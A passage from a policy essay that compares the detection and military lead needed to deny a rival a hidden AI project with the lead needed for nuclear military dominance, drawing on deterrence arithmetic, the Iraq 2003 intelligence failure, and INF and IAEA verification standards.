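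The rule also compares attacking now with never attacking, but an enforcer can often wait for better evidence. Suppose an attack causes a loss of 1, failing to stop a real project causes a loss of 20, and the probability that a project exists is 10 percent. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 2, so attacking at once is better than never attacking. Now suppose a year of investigation would settle the question at a loss of 0.1, and a real project has a 5 percent chance of finishing in that year. Investigating first, and attacking only if the project is real, has an expected loss of about 0.3. If the chance of finishing within the year is 50 percent, that loss rises to 1.15, and attacking at once is slightly better. When projects are slow, the enforcer therefore has time to check before attacking, which protects innocent states as well as the enforcer.

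Milder responses need less evidence because they do less harm if the suspicion is wrong. Daley suggests starting with closer inspection or suspension of market access, and MIRI lists responses ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure. A 1 percent chance that a secret project exists might justify requesting an inspection, but it would not justify an air strike. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response open, so their work cannot show how much certainty an enforcer needs.

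### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. After an American-led coalition invaded in March 2003, investigators searched the country and concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), by a panel the president had asked to explain the error, traces it partly to an earlier underestimate. In November 1990, the agencies had expected no Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated programme. Discoveries in 1991 proved them wrong and embarrassed them, and they became much more willing to suspect Iraq.

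The commission thinks this suspicion was reasonable at first but became a presumption. Analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some took contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. For example, Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for uranium centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

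This reasoning breaks Bayes' rule. If a search has a 50 percent chance of finding a programme that exists, an empty result should lower a suspicion of 50 percent to 33 percent. An analyst who attributes the empty result to good concealment leaves the suspicion at 50 percent or raises it, so no number of further searches can clear the suspect. The agencies also overestimated how much independent evidence they had. Almost all their information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, who had made it up.

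Better spying might not have settled the matter. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop the nuclear work and destroy his chemical and biological weapons, and the commission believes that doubts would have remained even if American intelligence had reached one of them. United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002 after almost four years away, but their findings were ambiguous, and Iraq could not supply the proof of absence that Washington was demanding.

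*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) explains the invasion with something close to the rule for acting. After the September 11 attacks, American leaders feared that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists, which raised H. They also expected to defeat Iraq easily, as in 1991, which kept C low. A small probability that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme was then enough for them to act. This fits the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the government should treat unlikely but disastrous threats as if they were certain. Iraq turned out to have no programme. North Korea did have one, but the United States did not invade because North Korea could have retaliated with heavy conventional attacks on the United States and its allies.

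The political scientist David Lake disagrees with Debs and Monteiro. He argues that biases and self-delusion led to the war, and that Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes. The commission supports him in finding that analysts mishandled the evidence, but it found no sign that political pressure had changed their judgments. Both explanations can be partly right, because analysts overrated weak evidence and the high stakes made even weak evidence seem sufficient. Better analysis would correct only the overrating, so an enforcer with excellent analysts could still attack an innocent state if it feared hidden AI projects enough.

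### How much detection it takes to deter

The enforcer may never have to act if the rival decides that cheating isn't worth the risk. Suppose the rival gains G from a project that the enforcer never finds, and loses L if the enforcer catches it. With a detection probability of p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative, and the threat deters the rival, when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

| Gain from success, compared with the loss from being caught | Detection probability needed |
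|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

If a hidden project would give the rival a decisive advantage, G is enormous. L is limited because the enforcer can take away only what it can reach, and it cannot easily threaten to overthrow a nuclear-armed government. The required p, the probability that the enforcer finds a project in time to stop it, then approaches certainty, which no search of a large country can provide. This is the strongest version of the objection, and it does not depend on the number of hidden sites.

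A project that escapes detection may still fail. If it has only a one in ten chance of producing decisive AI, the average gain is a tenth as large. A gain of ten times L then counts as L, and the requirement drops from 91 to 50 percent. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens heavy penalties, from deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden action less likely to work. Chip controls are a form of deterrence by denial.

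Fear of losing control of the AI also lowers G. Suppose L is 1, a controllable superintelligence is worth 10 to the rival, and an uncontrollable one is worth −20. If the rival sees a 10 percent chance of losing control, its average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7, and the enforcer needs a detection probability of 87.5 percent. At a 30 percent chance, the average gain is only 1, and the enforcer needs a detection probability of 50 percent. If the chance of losing control is above one third, the rival would lose on average by cheating, even with no risk of detection.

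The fear that uncontrollable AI will cause extinction can therefore make the enforcer more dangerous and the rival more cautious. The most dangerous combination is an enforcer that expects extinction and a rival that expects victory, because the enforcer would attack on slight evidence and only near-certain detection would deter the rival. The fear restrains the rival less if the rival thinks somebody else will build uncontrollable AI anyway, since its own restraint would not prevent the disaster.

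So far, a rival that obeys loses nothing. Under an imposed regime, obedience might mean permanent inferiority to the enforcer. If this costs the rival B, deterrence requires

p > (G + B) ÷ (G + L)

With G and L both at 10 and B at 5, the required detection probability rises from 50 to 75 percent. If B is as large as L, no detection probability is enough, because obeying is as bad as being caught. False accusations also raise the requirement, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to obey. If it expects punishment 20 percent of the time even when it obeys, and G equals L, the requirement rises from 50 to 60 percent.

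A lead in AI therefore affects deterrence in two opposite ways. If the enforcer is well ahead, a successful hidden project is less decisive, which reduces G. If G falls from ten times L to equal L, the enforcer needs only a 50 percent chance of detection instead of 91 percent, which supports the lower-bar claim. But the lead also gives the rival more to fear from obeying, which raises B unless the enforcer offers something in return.

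Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) reaches a related result with a model in which a state can invest in weapons and its opponent can attack first. If the opponent can see the investment perfectly, the threat of attack always prevents it, and there is no war. If the opponent sees it imperfectly, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the opponent may attack without conclusive evidence. In their discussion of Iraq, they add that war becomes more likely as information gets worse, or as the feared shift in power grows relative to the cost of war. Dangerous AI that a state can build in secret would make war more likely in both ways.

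Strong detection may also change a rival's strategy. Allison and Herzog expect a state that fears exposure to prefer "hedging", developing legal capabilities that it could later turn into weapons. If detection suddenly improves while a secret programme is under way, the state might abandon the programme or rush to finish it. An AI rival could hedge by building large declared data centres, so the enforcer would have to account for that danger even if the rival had no hidden sites.

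### Detection in time to respond

Arms control negotiators have long accepted that they cannot detect every violation. In 1981, Paul Nitze led the American delegation at the start of the talks that produced the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles. According to Hafemeister, Nitze called verification effective if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that it should also reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk.

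The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes a speech in which Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere. He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against this, and that the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on its own territory. But he argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without American intelligence noticing. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his Senate testimony, quotes him as expecting a secret force to have "steadily decreasing reliability".

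This standard was soon tested. In 1990, East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23 missiles, and Washington learned for the first time that three of Moscow's allies had them. The allies had 72 in all, which the Soviet Union had not declared and the inspection system had missed. That was few compared with the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty, and Hafemeister judges that none of the known violations was militarily significant. The treaty therefore met Nitze's standard, though it would have failed one that required proof of compliance.

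Nitze's argument applies only partly to AI. A hidden data center needs no flight tests or trained troops, and a secret AI system could become more capable over time, whereas hidden missiles would become less reliable. But hidden chips wear out, and a project with few of them may need many years. The enforcer can use that time, as Nitze would have, to find the violation before it matters.

The IAEA has put numbers on similar ideas. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a bomb. The middle column below gives the values from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, and the last column gives a suggested equivalent for AI.

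| Term | Nuclear value | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The smallest hidden stock of chips that could produce dangerous AI within an agreed period |
| Conversion time | 7–10 days for metal, up to 12 months for low-enriched uranium | Time from diverting the chips to having a dangerous model |
| Timeliness goal | One month, three months or one year, depending on the material | Conversion time minus the time needed to respond |
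| Detection probability | 90% ("high") or 20% ("low") | High enough to deter |
| False-alarm probability | 5% or less | Low enough for inspectors to investigate every alarm |

Inspectors use the detection probability to decide how much to check. Imagine a store with 100 containers of 2 kg of plutonium each. Taking a significant quantity would empty four of them. Inspectors who open six containers at random have at least a 20 percent chance of finding an empty one. They need to open 44 for a 90 percent chance, 68 for 99 percent and 97 for certainty. An alarm only begins an investigation, and the limit on false alarms keeps down the number of discrepancies inspectors have to look into.

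These standards are less strict than they look. The timeliness goal for plutonium metal is one month, although a state with everything ready could shape the metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Baker reports that critics consider the goals outdated because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster. Neither the 90 percent nor the 20 percent figure measures the chance of finding a secret plant. For a country as a whole, the agency can conclude that it has found no indication of undeclared material, which is weaker than proof that there is none. In principle, it can report a state just because it cannot verify compliance, but Baker finds that in practice it seems to report states only when there is fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

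An AI agency would have more trouble than the IAEA in choosing its significant quantity. The IAEA's 2022 glossary repeats the 2001 values for plutonium and uranium because the physics of a bomb has not changed. The AI equivalent would keep shrinking as algorithms improve. The glossary also describes setting detection targets for each state based on the routes it could take to a bomb. An AI agency could similarly demand more of a country with its own chip factories than of one that imports every chip.

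The agency could then work out how good its searches must be. The table assumes a constant detection rate and one year to respond after a discovery.

| Time the hidden project needs | Yearly chance of detection for 50% overall | For 90% overall | For 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 years | 16% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 years | 7% | 23% | 40% |
| 14 years | 5% | 16% | 30% |

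The secret weapons programmes that came to light took an average of seven years to discover, which implies about a 13 percent chance of discovery each year. At that rate, an enforcer would have an 84 percent chance of catching a 14-year project in time, but only a 13 percent chance for a two-year project. An enforcer could therefore meet a 90 percent standard if hidden projects are slow, but probably not if they are fast.

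### Near-certainty or residual risk

The preface to Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985) says total certainty is unobtainable and asks what scale of evasion would matter militarily. It also warns that arguments about verification often conceal arguments about whether arms control is desirable at all. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, from the stricter side of the 1980s American debate, criticized officials for assuming that secret violations would bring no significant advantage. Its main examples were a new Soviet missile, the SS-25, and missile-tracking radars. Hafemeister agrees that the SS-25 and the radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the agreements, but considers the radar militarily insignificant because it would have helped little in shooting down American missiles. In this case, the two sides disagreed less about what inspectors or satellites could see than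 about how much the violations mattered.

Daley describes a similar dispute over nuclear tests. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens its seismic signal, so opponents of a test ban could argue that any chance of such a test made the ban unacceptable. Supporters replied that hiding a test this way was difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable evasion as grounds for rejecting the agreement.

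Demanding near-certain detection is easier to justify for AI than it was for missiles. A few hidden missiles would barely have changed a balance between thousands of warheads, but one hidden superintelligence might overturn the balance of power and leave no later chance to correct the mistake. If a hidden project could finish within a year or two, an enforcer that accepted a 10 percent chance of missing it would be taking a very large risk.

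But rejecting an imperfect regime is also risky. Suppose a rival has a 50 percent chance of building dangerous AI in the next ten years if nobody tries to stop it, and a 5 percent chance under an imperfect regime. Rejecting the regime because 5 percent is too high would leave the risk at 50 percent. The comparison must also include wars that start by mistake. If false alarms create a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance over the decade is about 10 percent, and the regime is still much safer than none. At 7 percent a year, the chance over the decade is 52 percent, and the regime is worse than none if the war would be as bad as the AI. Demanding more certainty that no secret project exists can push the enforcer towards this higher risk of war, because with the same evidence it can miss fewer projects only by accepting more false alarms.

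Some of the disagreement is about facts that governments could test. Daley proposes that governments agree in advance on which methods of evasion to consider, have independent teams repeat the tests, and report how uncertain the results are. The only public test of how well satellites find data centers included four sites below 10 MW. A government could learn much more by building disguised sites on its own territory, mixing them with ordinary buildings such as hospitals, and recording how many disguised sites its analysts miss and how many ordinary buildings they wrongly flag.

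## Whether military dominance faces the same search problem

Military dominance over a nuclear-armed rival requires a search similar to the one for hidden AI projects, so the need to search doesn't by itself make denial look harder than dominance. To avoid retaliation, an attacker has to carry out a disarming strike, which means finding and destroying nearly all the rival's warheads, or the launchers that carry them, before the rival can use them.

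A weaker kind of dominance doesn't require this search. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from weapons that would bring sweeping advantages but leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon that cripples infrastructure. A country with only such weapons could win battles but would still have to fear retaliation. The lower-bar claim compares denial with a decisive advantage, which only a strategic monopoly would provide.

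### What a disarming strike has to find

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,400. A strike that destroyed 95 percent would leave 31 Chinese warheads or 220 Russian ones. To expect fewer than one survivor, the attacker would have to destroy more than 99.8 percent of China's warheads or 99.97 percent of Russia's. Even if an average of one warhead survived, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one survivor, assuming each warhead survives independently.

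However, the attacker doesn't have to search for every warhead separately. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), China has 343 silos for long-range missiles, all at fixed locations. The harder targets are its six submarines, with 12 missiles each, and its 132 road-mobile launchers for long-range missiles. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that China and Russia keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. An attack without warning would therefore have to locate only the few submarines at sea.

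| Situation | Targets to locate | Chance of finding each that gives a 90% chance of finding all |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack, one submarine at sea | 1 | 90% |
| Surprise attack, three submarines at sea | 3 | 96.5% |
| China on alert, all submarines and mobile launchers dispersed | 138 | 99.9% |

Surprise makes the search far easier, but China can remove that advantage by dispersing its forces. It would probably do so in a crisis over AI, when an enforcer would be most likely to consider a strike.

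The attacker must also destroy the targets it finds. If it located all 138 and each weapon had a 99 percent chance of destroying its target, it would destroy them all only 25 percent of the time. Using two independent weapons per target would raise that to almost 99 percent. Extra weapons can therefore compensate for unreliable ones, but they don't help against a submarine the attacker hasn't found.

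### Whether AI could make such a strike possible

An attacker with missile defence does not need to destroy every warhead. The table gives the share of an arsenal that a strike must destroy for the attacker to expect fewer than one warhead to get through. It counts every warhead as able to reach the attacker, which makes the task look somewhat harder than it is.

| Surviving warheads that defences stop | China (620 warheads) | Russia (4,400 warheads) |
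|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.95% |
| 90% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 84% | 97.7% |

Current defences are far too weak for this. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each 55 percent accurate. If one Chinese submarine escaped and fired 12 single-warhead missiles, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one warhead got through, even if all 44 interceptors engaged them. Decoys would raise that chance. Pimpale's plan needs thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

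The plan depends on AI making such hardware cheap. Pimpale's article for AI Frontiers gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. The side with the missiles wins that spending race, but loses if AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000. At two American rocket companies, research, development and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. Eliminating all of it would cut costs only by a factor of two or three, so the tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts also requires much cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale argues that this is possible because testing and design account for much of the price of parts.

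Finding submarines is even less certain. Radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions, and lasers might reach 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Both methods reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, so Pimpale relies on underwater drones to follow each one.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that all this would work. A defender can respond cheaply by playing recorded submarine sounds underwater, covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. If China built four convincing dummies for each of its 132 mobile launchers, an attacker would have to follow 660 vehicles. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike against the real targets. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines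 to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. The political scientist James Fearon also argues, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that artificial general intelligence will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability.

Much of this disagreement is about speed. Pimpale expects an attacker to need two to five years after achieving a sufficient AI lead, and to improve its methods faster than the defender can respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) illustrates how slow a response can be with a new class of American submarine. Construction of the first one began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Faster research could expose a weakness long before a navy can replace its ships. Netting and dummy launchers take much less time, so mobile launchers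 may be easier to protect than submarines during rapid change.

The attacker's tolerance for damage also matters. Winter-Levy describes a mainly academic view that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", long part of American policy, see a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Dominance, like denial, therefore has strict and loose standards, and comparing strict denial with loose dominance would bias the result toward finding denial harder.

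### How a surviving warhead differs from a surviving AI site

A missile from a surviving submarine could reach its target in about half an hour, but a surviving AI site may need years to produce anything dangerous, which gives the enforcer more chances to find it. Not all warheads are ready to launch, however. China stores most of its warheads apart from their launchers, and Kristensen and Korda think perhaps 34 were deployed in January 2026. A stored warhead is no immediate threat unless a launcher and its crew also survive. A hidden AI site could also become dangerous much sooner if it had a stolen model, which it could put to work within days.

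The attacker has some idea of how many warheads it must destroy, but its count is less precise than a disarming strike requires. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 Chinese warheads to the forces they observe only if they assign up to 160 to new silos. In 1999, an American intelligence study projected that China would have more than 460 warheads by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. Estimates for Russia differ by about 200. Official declarations ended in February 2026, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired. An attacker cannot be confident of destroying 99.8 percent of an arsenal if its count might be wrong by a quarter. Extra warheads matter less if there are no launchers for them, and launchers are easier to count.

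An enforcer of AI denial doesn't even know whether there is anything to find. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". That is true of AI capabilities and hidden sites, but only partly of chips. Chip accounting can put an upper limit on the size of a hidden project, but not on the number of buildings it occupies.

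A disarming strike has to succeed everywhere within minutes, whereas denial must hold for years, so neither is simply easier. Denial can fail in any year, but an enforcer that misses a site this year may find it the next. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a ten-year project with at least a year left to respond, the enforcer needs only about a 23 percent chance of finding it each year. A single sighting of a data center also remains useful because the data center stays where it is. An attacker has to know where every submarine is at the same moment, and because submarines move, a position from the day before may be useless.

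False alarms are a smaller problem for a nuclear attacker than for an enforcer of AI limits. An attacker that hits a dummy launcher in the middle of a nuclear strike wastes a weapon, so if it has enough weapons, it can compensate for poor identification by hitting every suspicious vehicle. An enforcer that bombs a hospital because it resembled a data center has attacked an innocent target, perhaps in a state that had obeyed the limit. An enforcer trying to avoid war therefore cannot bomb every suspicious building.

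### Using force against a nuclear-armed state

So far, denial looks easier than a disarming strike on the points that depend on time, but this comparison assumes that the enforcer can stop the projects it finds. Bombing a data center in China would leave all of China's warheads intact.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over an activity that seems harmless. They add that either might still risk nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the other side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. A hidden project would give no such warning, so the enforcer would have to take the same risk on weaker evidence.

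*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for when a disarming strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the fixed cost of attacking. The attacker must gain at least

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If I is small, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success needs a gain of at least one-ninth of D. With a 50 percent chance, the gain has to be as large as D.

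The risk of attacking data centers has to be calculated differently, because the rival could still retaliate and would decide whether to do so. Suppose a disarming strike would leave China with 31 warheads, 5 percent of its arsenal, and China would fire them all. An attack on data centers alone would leave all 620. If there were a 5 percent chance that China fired all 620 in response, the enforcer would again face 31 warheads on average. The limited attack is therefore less dangerous to the enforcer only if the chance of full retaliation is smaller than the share of warheads that a disarming strike would miss.

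As the enforcer's weapons improve, a disarming strike would miss a smaller share of the rival's weapons, perhaps 1 percent. The enforcer would then be safer if it disarmed the rival before attacking its data centers, unless the chance of retaliation for a limited attack is also below 1 percent. This comparison does not count the victims in the rival country. Pimpale estimates that a strike could kill millions, although very accurate weapons with small warheads might reduce that to tens of thousands.

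A rival is more likely to retaliate if it thinks it would lose a lot by accepting denial. Winter-Levy describes disputes between nuclear powers as contests of nerves, in which the side that cares more has the advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters that Russia considers vital. A larger lead in AI might not help an enforcer much either, until the lead was large enough for the enforcer to disarm the rival.

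China might well consider AI vital. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Disempowerment here means the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would see denial as an early stage of defeat, especially if the enforcer kept developing AI itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory that states may fight because they can't make binding promises about the future. An enforcer can promise not to exploit its lead, but it may be unable to prove that it will keep the promise.

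Sabotage that the rival cannot trace would carry less risk, but Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme. A hidden site with few outside connections would be especially hard to attack this way.

### Whether victory would end the search

An enforcer that achieved dominance could demand access to any building, but it would still have to decide where to look. If 30,000 buildings could hold a project, inspecting 300 a year would take a century. An occupying army that could inspect 10,000 a year would need three years, which is fast enough to stop a slow project, but a two-year project might finish first. The enforcer could also close chip factories and question staff whose government could no longer protect them, so its search would be much better than an outsider's.

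Dominance does not necessarily involve occupation, however. Pimpale writes that a state able to disarm a rival could strike without warning, or could reveal its strength and hope that the rival gives in. In the second case, the rival's government would remain in charge and might agree to stop AI development but continue it in secret. The threat of destruction would deter cheating only to the extent that the enforcer could detect it.

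Even an occupation may not give the victor the control it wants. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban, but lost both wars. In Iraq, however, the search after the 2003 invasion settled the question that inspectors had left open. Victory can therefore make a search much more effective, but only if the victor also controls the territory.

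### A lead in weapons and a lead in intelligence

The enforcer's lead in weapons and its lead in intelligence could grow at different rates. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat AI-controlled weapons and AI-assisted intelligence work as separate threats to nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike needs both, because the attacker has to locate the targets and destroy them. AI denial with the rival's consent needs only some intelligence and perhaps no lead in weapons.

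A short AI lead could also improve the search for data centers long before it made a disarming strike possible. Winter-Levy thinks that the United States probably already has more data from satellites and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. A better AI system could search that data without new hardware, whereas interceptors and new satellites take years to build. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, but the military programme would take two to five years even after the lead became large enough.

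The rival could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and prepare for them, but it might not notice a better method of analysing images. This secrecy helps an enforcer find AI sites, but a rival that cannot see what the enforcer has learned may fear the worst.

The two searches also use some of the same tools. The radar satellites that Pimpale wants for tracking submarines and mobile launchers could also image construction sites at night and through clouds. China could not easily tell whether the United States had built such a network to enforce an AI limit or to prepare a first strike. The AI Frontiers article predicts that countries that fear their deterrent is vulnerable will build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning of attack. An enforcer could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war just by getting better at finding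 data centers.

### Where denial keeps the lower bar

Which goal needs the larger margin depends on the compute threshold, the rival's consent and the enforcer's tolerance for error.

| Case | Lead in weapons that denial needs | Lead in intelligence that denial needs | Compared with dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival consents, high threshold, some risk accepted | None | Little or none | Much lower |
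| Rival consents, low threshold, near-certainty required | None | No realistic lead is enough | Denial fails whatever the lead |
| No consent, enforcer only restricts chips | None | Enough to trace chips | Lower, but only while the rival has too few chips |
| No consent, enforcer attacks a nuclear-armed rival that would retaliate | Enough to disarm the rival | Enough to find both AI sites and nuclear forces | About the same |
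| As above, with a low threshold and near-certainty required | Enough to disarm the rival | Enough to find even very small sites | Higher |
| No consent, rival without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally | Less than a great power already has | Enough to find the sites | Lower, but both may already be within reach |

Denial has its clearest advantage over military dominance when an agreement sets a high threshold. At 10^27 FLOP, the enforcer has to find sites of about 80,000 H100e, and inspectors can check the declared sites. If the enforcer accepts a 10 percent risk of missing a slow project, it needs a far lower success rate than the 99.8 percent required for a disarming strike. At 10^24 FLOP, the smallest relevant site has about 80 H100e, and even a much larger lead would not make near-certain detection realistic. A low threshold could still work if the enforcer tolerates small violations,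 because chip accounting limits how far a cheater can get.

Without consent, the chips a rival runs openly may be a bigger problem than its hidden sites. If China has about 1.8 million H100e, including smuggled chips, it could pass 10^27 FLOP in about 16 days by running them all openly. Restricting its supply of new chips would slow later projects but wouldn't keep it below that threshold. This form of denial needs a smaller lead than dominance only if dangerous AI requires far more computing power than the rival can assemble. Better algorithms could end that advantage even if the enforcer found every site.

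To stop open projects, the enforcer has to persuade the rival or use force. If the rival would tolerate limited sabotage, force may require a smaller military lead than dominance does. If the rival would respond with nuclear weapons, the enforcer must either accept that risk or be able to disarm the rival first. If it has to be able to disarm the rival, denial requires the same lead in weapons as dominance, plus a search for AI sites. How much that search adds depends on the threshold. Finding a few very large data centers would add little to the work of tracking a nuclear arsenal, but searching thousands of possible sites the size of a shipping container could take longer than winning the war.
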